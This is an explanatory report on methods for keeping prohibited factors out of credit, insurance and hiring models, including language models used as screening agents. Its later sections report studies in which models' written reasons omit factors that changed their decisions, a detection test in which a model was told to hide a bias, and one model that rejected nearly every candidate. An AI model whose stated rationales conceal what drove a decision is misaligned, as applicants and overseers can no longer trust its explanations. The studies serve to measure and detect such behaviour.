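Many insurers know a sensitive characteristic for only some of their customers. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network designed for this case. The network takes only permitted inputs and produces a price for each group, and the insurer averages these prices. During training it also learns to predict the missing group labels. On artificial data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every label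 was known, and much more accurate than one trained only on the customers with labels when many labels were missing.

### Removing the part that the factor predicts

Another approach changes the inputs before training. The developer predicts each input from group membership and keeps only what is left over, called the residual:

adjusted x = x − average of x in the person's group.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, combine this with a limit on how much of the variation in the predictions group membership can explain. In the credit example, a short history counts as 1 and a long one as 0. The averages are 0.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B, so a short history becomes 0.8 for a member of A and 0.2 for a member of B. A model fitted to the adjusted variable alone gives these scores:

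| Applicant | Recorded default rate | Blind model | Include-then-average | Predicted part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long history | 5% | 7% | 10% | 11.5% |
| A, short history | 10% | 18% | 15% | 16.5% |
| B, long history | 15% | 7% | 10% | 8.5% |
| B, short history | 20% | 18% | 15% | 13.5% |
| Gap between group averages | 13 points | 6.6 points | 3 points | 0 |

The gap disappears, but two people with the same credit history get different scores because they belong to different groups. The lender also needs to know or estimate each applicant's group when it calculates the score. An American lender could hardly defend doing this for race or sex.

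When group membership is not recorded, Lin and Booth look for clusters in the other inputs and estimate the probability that each person belongs to each cluster. They report substantially smaller group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy on three standard data sets, including Adult. In a lender's data, though, the clusters might reflect groups such as students and pensioners rather than the protected groups.

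Subtracting averages does not remove clues that lie only in combinations of variables. In the earlier example of housing and car ownership, the subtraction would change nothing, because the groups' averages were already equal.

### Training against a second model

*Adversarial training* deals with combinations by training two models together. One predicts default. The other, the adversary, receives the first model's score and predicts the applicant's group from it. The developer adjusts the first model to minimise

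prediction error − λ × adversary's error,

while adjusting the adversary to make its own error as small as possible. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group. Once training ends, the lender discards the adversary and scores applicants without group data.

If credit history is the only input, hiding the group completely from the adversary would make the score useless. Any difference between the scores for long and short histories would let the adversary predict the group correctly 80 per cent of the time, so the first model would have to score everyone at 12.5 per cent. With more inputs, the first model can offset one clue to the group with another and keep more of its accuracy.

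Blattner and Spiess tested a version of this on American credit data. Some tools minimised a weighted sum of prediction error and the gap between groups' average scores, and one of these added an adversary. Another automated tool tried many combinations of variables and settings without using group data. The automated tools reduced disparities, including on a second data set with a different mix of applicants. Which one worked best depended on the type of model and the measure of disparity. By contrast, dropping the variables most responsible for disparities made predictions considerably worse without significantly improving fairness.

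The result is only as reliable as the adversary, because a more flexible model trained later might still recover the group from the score. The improvement may also fail to carry over to new data, as in the medical imaging studies.

### Adjusting one flagged variable

Sharma proposes changing only the variables that fail the test for revealing values described earlier. A simple version would be to cap length of credit history, so that very long histories no longer reveal an applicant's age. The general version adds a correction g, calculated from the applicant's other inputs, and chooses g to minimise

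highest share of group members in any band of the adjusted variable + λ × size of the correction.

In tests on artificial data, keeping highly predictive proxies raised a model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 over deleting them. After adjustment, every proxy passed the test, and the highly predictive ones retained 68 to 90 per cent of that gain. For weakly predictive proxies, the original gain was at most 0.012, and the share retained varied from 39 to 137 per cent, mostly because of noise.

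Sharma also used Californian census data to predict income. The test flagged education because about 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with about 12 per cent of everyone. One adjustment lowered the highest share to 24 per cent and kept 89 per cent of education's contribution to AUC. A stronger adjustment lowered the share to 14 per cent and kept about half of the contribution. Adding random noise until the share fell to 26 per cent kept only about 11 per cent of the contribution.

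A weakness of this design is that the final model receives both the adjusted variable and the inputs used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn the correction, reverse it and recover the original variable. Some of the retained accuracy may come from this. Like the test, the method handles only one variable at a time.

### Searching among equally accurate models

A lender can also train many models and choose one with a smaller disparity. This can work because equally accurate models that make different decisions about individuals may also select different shares of each group, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out.

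Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained models on different random parts of the same data. They used three public data sets, one of them on mortgages, and trained 5,000 models for each combination of method and sample. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. Training all of the roughly four million models on rented computers would have cost about $165.

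Critics of such searches ask when a lender may stop, since the next model could always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a rule that compares costs and benefits. The lender stops when

chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is < cost of one model / value of reducing the gap by one unit.

If a model costs $10 to train and a one-point reduction in the gap is worth $1,000, the search ends when the expected improvement from another model falls below 0.01 points. The lender doesn't know the expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. In the tests, further models brought almost no improvement after about 60. But the samples had only 3,000 records, and models trained on millions of credit files would probably differ less from one another and cost more to train.

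Lenders' own searches are usually much narrower. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance. Most of those who described a search said their firms removed one variable at a time and retrained the model, an approach close to the one that failed in Blattner and Spiess's tests. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

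Managers often refused to give up any accuracy. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, yet would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

American law has never settled how much a firm must spend on less discriminatory alternatives. In 2020 the federal housing department said an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it said some extra cost would not rule an alternative out. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to make reasonable efforts to search. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* would leave the burden with plaintiffs if they can get data for testing. Since the 2026 change to Regulation B, any such duty on lenders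 depends mainly on housing law and state law.

### Blind models that reward irrelevant features

Several of these methods use the prohibited factor in training to reduce a disparity but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that such models may still treat groups differently, but less openly and less accurately.

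Researchers simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. When the researchers trained a model without access to gender to equalise hiring rates between men and women, it succeeded by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with short hair and more than 12 years' experience, and hired long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired before.

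The same thing happened with real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate bias. The other variables predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the correction favoured applicants near the cut-off who resembled women. Of the 43 people it newly rejected, five were women whose other characteristics were more typical of men.

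If an employer must hire fixed shares of men and women, the most accurate choice is to take the best-qualified people from each group, using a separate cut-off for each. A blind model, which cannot use sex, either picks the same people or is less accurate when it hires the same shares. In the admissions data, the ratio of women's admission rate to men's was 71.4 per cent with no correction, and the blind method could raise it only to 77.6 per cent. Separate cut-offs raised it to nearly 100 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

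Lipton and colleagues also see a bad incentive, because a developer can improve a blind model of this kind by adding variables that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job.

This criticism applies to adversarial training and to other methods that aim for equal outcomes. In the hiring example, include-then-average would give hair length no weight, because past hiring did not depend on it. But the full difference in hiring rates would remain, because it came from experience. If past employers had been prejudiced against women, a blind model would have penalised long hair, and averaging would have removed that penalty.

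### May a lender train with the prohibited factor?

Defenders of these methods point out that, in most of them, the finished model never receives the applicant's race or sex and gives the same score to people with identical files. Lipton and colleagues compare this with designing a fair test in advance, which they think fits well with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. Prince and Schwarcz go further and suggest that the law could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables, which is the purpose of include-then-average. Xiang (2022) argues that, as a technical matter, reducing algorithmic bias requires using protected characteristics or proxies for them.

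The opposing argument is that the law forbids taking race into account, and that training is part of making the decision. Lipton and colleagues themselves give a reason not to rely on blindness when scoring. If the permitted inputs x reveal the group d exactly, so that d = g(x), any rule f(x, d) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking d as an input. They see no reason why the law should treat the rewritten rule as less suspect.

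Black and colleagues found that lenders commonly take the cautious approach of keeping race data away from the people who build models. One firm told modellers to change a model but did not let them see the analysis that had found a disparity. Another limits how many times modellers can query an automatic bias estimator, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could in effect extract the demographic information.

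The method's purpose may matter more under the amended Regulation B, which judges proxies by intent. A model trained to narrow a racial gap is easier to describe as deliberately favouring a group than one trained to stop race from distorting the weight given to credit history. This distinction is untested, and Sharma notes that the law on using demographic data in model development is unsettled. Age is an easier case because a qualifying credit scoring system may use it openly.

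In Europe, the AI Act's exception for correcting bias could allow a developer to train with data on ethnicity if nothing else would correct the bias adequately. The restrictions on ethnic data do not apply to data on sex, so an insurer that may not price by sex can more easily use it in training.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it tries to equalise | When it needs the prohibited factor | Can the lender explain the score? |
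|---|---|---|---|
| Include-then-average | The treatment of people with the same permitted inputs, with no group effect in the weights | Training | Yes, if the model is readable |
| Removing the predicted part | Groups' average inputs and scores | Training and scoring, though it can be estimated | Only by comparing applicants with their own group |
| Adversarial training | The whole distribution of scores | Training | It can state the reasons but may be unable to justify them |
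| Adjusting a flagged variable | The share of group members across the variable's values | Training | With difficulty, because the adjusted value depends on other inputs |
| Searching many models | Approval rates, as far as accuracy allows | Comparing finished models | Yes, if the candidates are readable |
| Separate cut-offs | Approval rates | Every decision | Yes, but group membership is part of the reason |

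The last column may determine which method a lender chooses if it has to send denial notices. Adversarial training could produce a scorecard that awards points for a variable like hair length, which the lender could report accurately but could not defend. An adjusted education variable might have different values for two people with the same diploma, so "education" would no longer describe the model's input.

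Include-then-average is the easiest method to combine with a readable model. In an additive model, the developer only replaces the group's term with a constant and leaves every other curve unchanged. When a notice then lists "length of credit history", that variable is worth 5 points, which is its effect within each group. A search can also keep the reasons readable if the candidates are scorecards or small trees, but the one it selects may still contain the proxy effect.

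## Can language models be kept to stated reasons and away from prohibited ones?

A *language model* writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. An employer can use one as a decision agent by giving it a CV and asking whether to interview the candidate, and a lender can do the same with a loan application. The model usually comes from another company, which trained it on vast amounts of general text.

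A language model's input is free text, so there is no column for race or sex to delete. Names, pronouns, colleges, clubs and writing style can all give clues to such traits. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English, and in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower after researchers added disability-related awards. This is redundant encoding again, except that a language model has already learned from its training text what such details suggest about people.

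An employer also can't refit the model with the factor included, the way the FTC did with insurance scores. But free text allows a more direct test, in which a researcher changes only one detail, such as the name, and sees whether the decision changes.

### Removing identifying text

Employers often remove names and other identifying details from CVs before screening them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the remaining text reveals. They generated 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups.

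Language models could identify the intended groups from the CVs almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, but inferred gender from several weaker clues. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 when the CVs listed only languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each CV with the same CV without the added details. Versions associated with Chinese men did best on average, and those associated with Indian and Malay women were among the worst. The win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Some activities may have suggested useful skills, as a robotics club might. But in a further test of four models, the CVs differed only in the stated language, which no job required, and the Chinese-associated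 version still won most often. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real CVs may contain weaker clues.

An employer could also remove these sections, but would lose relevant information when a job requires a second language. Education raises the same problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised CVs. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

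### Telling a model to ignore a factor

Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and instruct the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks checked whether it still worked when the prompt was more like one a real employer would use.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B), all released in 2024 or 2025. They screened real CVs from IT workers, with names changed to suggest a black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

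With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. The researchers then added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10 per cent of candidates. (Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under that limit, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.)

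The largest gap was 12 points, averaged over the four instructions. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it.

In lending, instructions have had mixed effects. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made 8,373 pairs from mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Each pair placed the same applicant in two neighbourhoods with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area, one with a high minority population and one mostly white. The prompts gave the neighbourhood's minority share but not the applicant's race. The researchers tested three small open models from 2024 and a version of one adapted for finance.

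Mistral 7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. The other models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by these average margins:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Llama adapted for finance | 8.8 points | 8.2 points | 9.7 points |
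| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |

A general instruction to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

These figures may overstate what would happen at a lender. The applications contained no credit scores, so the models had less financial information to go on. The researchers used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on, which may have made the models follow the instructions less closely. A lender could also leave the minority share out of the prompt.

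An instruction that narrows the gap between groups may still not produce the decision the model would have made without knowing the person's group. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured this difference. They tested GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Qwen2.5 7B on 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, adapted from an earlier data set. They ran each scenario with eight combinations of race and gender and once with neither.

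GPT-4.1's log odds of answering yes when given race and gender differed by an average of 3.85 from its log odds when blind to them. The difference grew to 4.64 when the researchers told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have answered if it hadn't known them. These instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Not all of these shifts would change a decision, because when the model is almost certain of its answer, its log odds can change a lot without the answer switching between yes and no.

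Christian and Mazor had more success when they gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only a redacted scenario. Both models usually adopted that answer, and the significant group differences disappeared. The models were less reliable at redacting the scenarios themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24 per cent of cases, and a third of its redacted versions still contained gendered pronouns. Even perfectly redacting names and pronouns would leave the kinds of clues that Tan and colleagues studied.

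### Editing the model's internal activations

Developers can also try to remove the factor inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. The average activations for text about men and text about women differ, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction. Karvonen and Marks neutralised this direction with the formula

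v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v is the original list, u is the direction scaled to length one, v · u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose text about men averages 2 along u and text about women averages 6, so b is 4. Every activation, including one at 5.5, then moves to 4 along u and keeps its position in all directions at right angles to u.

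The researchers calculated the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial scenarios. They then applied the edit to every token in every layer of the model. The edit doesn't require information about a candidate's group.

In the four open models, editing reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when college membership was the only clue to race, even though the artificial scenarios had signalled race through names. Most models lost little accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The drop was 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models.

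This method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an employer that rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet would have to rely on the company that runs the model to apply it.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, presents a more exact edit. It changes the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared change, while ensuring that no linear formula can predict the group better than a constant guess. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to removing the direction between the group averages when the activations are uncorrelated and on a common scale. If each person's group is known, LEACE subtracts the part of the activations that group membership predicts. This is the method of subtracting group averages described earlier, applied to activations instead of credit data.

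It would therefore also miss clues that lie only in combinations, such as housing and car ownership in the earlier example. Equal averages can also hide differences among people who are equally qualified. Suppose qualified women average 1 along some direction and qualified men average −1, while the reverse holds for unqualified people. Women and men have the same overall average if the four groups are the same size, but a hiring decision could still treat qualified men and women differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasing a factor across everyone from erasing it separately at each level of the outcome.

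An edit can change what a model writes and still leave the factor recoverable from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits that switch the gender expressed by Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Before editing, a classifier could recover the original gender from the activations 78 per cent of the time. After three simpler edits, newly trained classifiers recovered it 89 to 99 per cent of the time, although the model's next word usually matched the new gender. The paper's own nonlinear edit reduced this to 63 per cent, but made the person's profession harder to predict. Because these edits switch gender rather than erase it, they may leave a trace by moving the two groups in opposite directions.

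### Does the written rationale mention what changed the decision?

A language model can write a fluent reason for every decision, but that reason may not match what produced the decision. The same is true of post-hoc explanations of credit models. A language model may therefore appear to satisfy an explainability constraint without satisfying it.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning in the tests where they had found significant gaps and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic details changed, and none of the reasoning acknowledged race or gender either.

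*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors that influence a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its reasoning. One language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, software writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that reduces or removes it. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning. The researchers test whether the factor pushes decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, allowing for the number of factors tested. They count the influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs in which the decision changed.

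They tested seven models released in 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications for each task. These are some of the unmentioned influences they found:

| Model | Task | Factor | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority religion | +3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loans | Proficient English | +4.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loans | Formal writing | +4.4 points |
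| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | +4.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Hiring | Name associated with black people | +3.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admissions | Female applicant | +4.3 points |

Every reported gender effect favoured women, and every reported racial effect favoured the minority group. For the religion effect, Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the changed decisions. In one pair, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

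To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a bias and either hide it or state it. The method found 85 per cent of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones.

The test is less informative about individual decisions when an effect is small. Suppose adding a factor changes 6 per cent of decisions from no to yes and 3 per cent from yes to no. The net effect is 3 points, but if chance alone changes 3 per cent each way, chance accounts for two thirds of all the changes. Completely accurate rationales would then cite the factor in only a third of the changed decisions, barely above the researchers' threshold. Citation rates as low as 12 per cent are harder to explain this way.

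Demographic details appeared much more often in the reasoning of Grok 4.1 Fast than in that of the other models. For one racial factor, Grok's reasoning mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary applications, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But the method also counts a statement that a factor is irrelevant as a mention, and Grok's loan reasoning often included such statements about demographics. These statements would be inaccurate if demographics had affected the decision.

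The mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues found errors in the models' stated reasons. The models had to choose from the nine standard reasons that American lenders report for mortgage refusals. The applications contained no credit history, but the finance model still cited it. When that model refused both versions of an application from a mostly black neighbourhood in Georgia, it cited credit history for 52.6 per cent of the original versions and 45.9 per cent of the white-neighbourhood versions.

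Mistral 7B had almost no gap in refusals, but its stated reasons still differed. For refused applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, its stated reason was "other" 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent for the white-neighbourhood versions. A lender that copied "other" into a denial notice would probably not meet Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons. Anti-bias instructions made the problem more common. Without them, the models used "other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, compared with 35 when the models were instructed to comply with the Act.

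### Does asking for reasons make decisions fairer?

Even an incomplete rationale might be useful if writing it made the decision depend less on a prohibited factor. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking models to explain their reasoning in two or three sentences before each verdict. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons, but some models improved and others got worse.

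Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three open models from 2025 that can write long reasoning before they answer. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit card default. Changing each person's recorded sex or race altered about 1.7 per cent of predictions when the models answered without reasoning, and 8.6 per cent when they reasoned first.

However, reasoning did not consistently favour either group. It widened the gap between groups in four of the nine tests, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one. Long reasoning may make answers sensitive to any small change in wording, even one unrelated to sex or race. The models always output their most likely next token, so random sampling cannot be the cause, but this sensitivity could be.

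### Results for newer models

The direction of the gaps has changed since the first widely used chatbots. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a black or white candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9 points. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

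A model that favours women in one task may not do so in another. Keita and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for candidates with identical qualifications. All five gave higher average estimates for the male versions of the candidates, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. Part of the difference came from adjectives and phrases that the researchers had matched to gender stereotypes. When they used the same wording for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

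For some recent models, changing a candidate's demographic details has little more effect than running the same application twice. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that such changes had no statistically significant effect on the scores or rankings that two 2026 models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave to CVs. Luna's shortlists changed at rates of 24.5 to 50.0 per cent after demographic changes, but they also changed 29.6 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated the test without changing the CVs. This instability can hide a real bias, and it is also a problem for candidates whose chances depend on which run the employer happens to use.

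Other tests of recent models still find large differences between demographic groups. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested models on economic guidance in an Indian setting, changing only the person's demographic group. The answers differed by an average of 8.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 28.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, which had no significant gap in the hiring test. These averages measure the size of the differences and do not show whether a model consistently favoured one group.

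Test results also depend on how the prompt signals the group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the share of decisions against demographic groups from the share in their favour. When the prompt stated the group outright, the result was +11.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model had to infer the group from a name, the results were −17.5 and −5.8. Real CVs contain names, so an employer that tested Gemini only with explicit labels would have been wrong about the direction of its bias.
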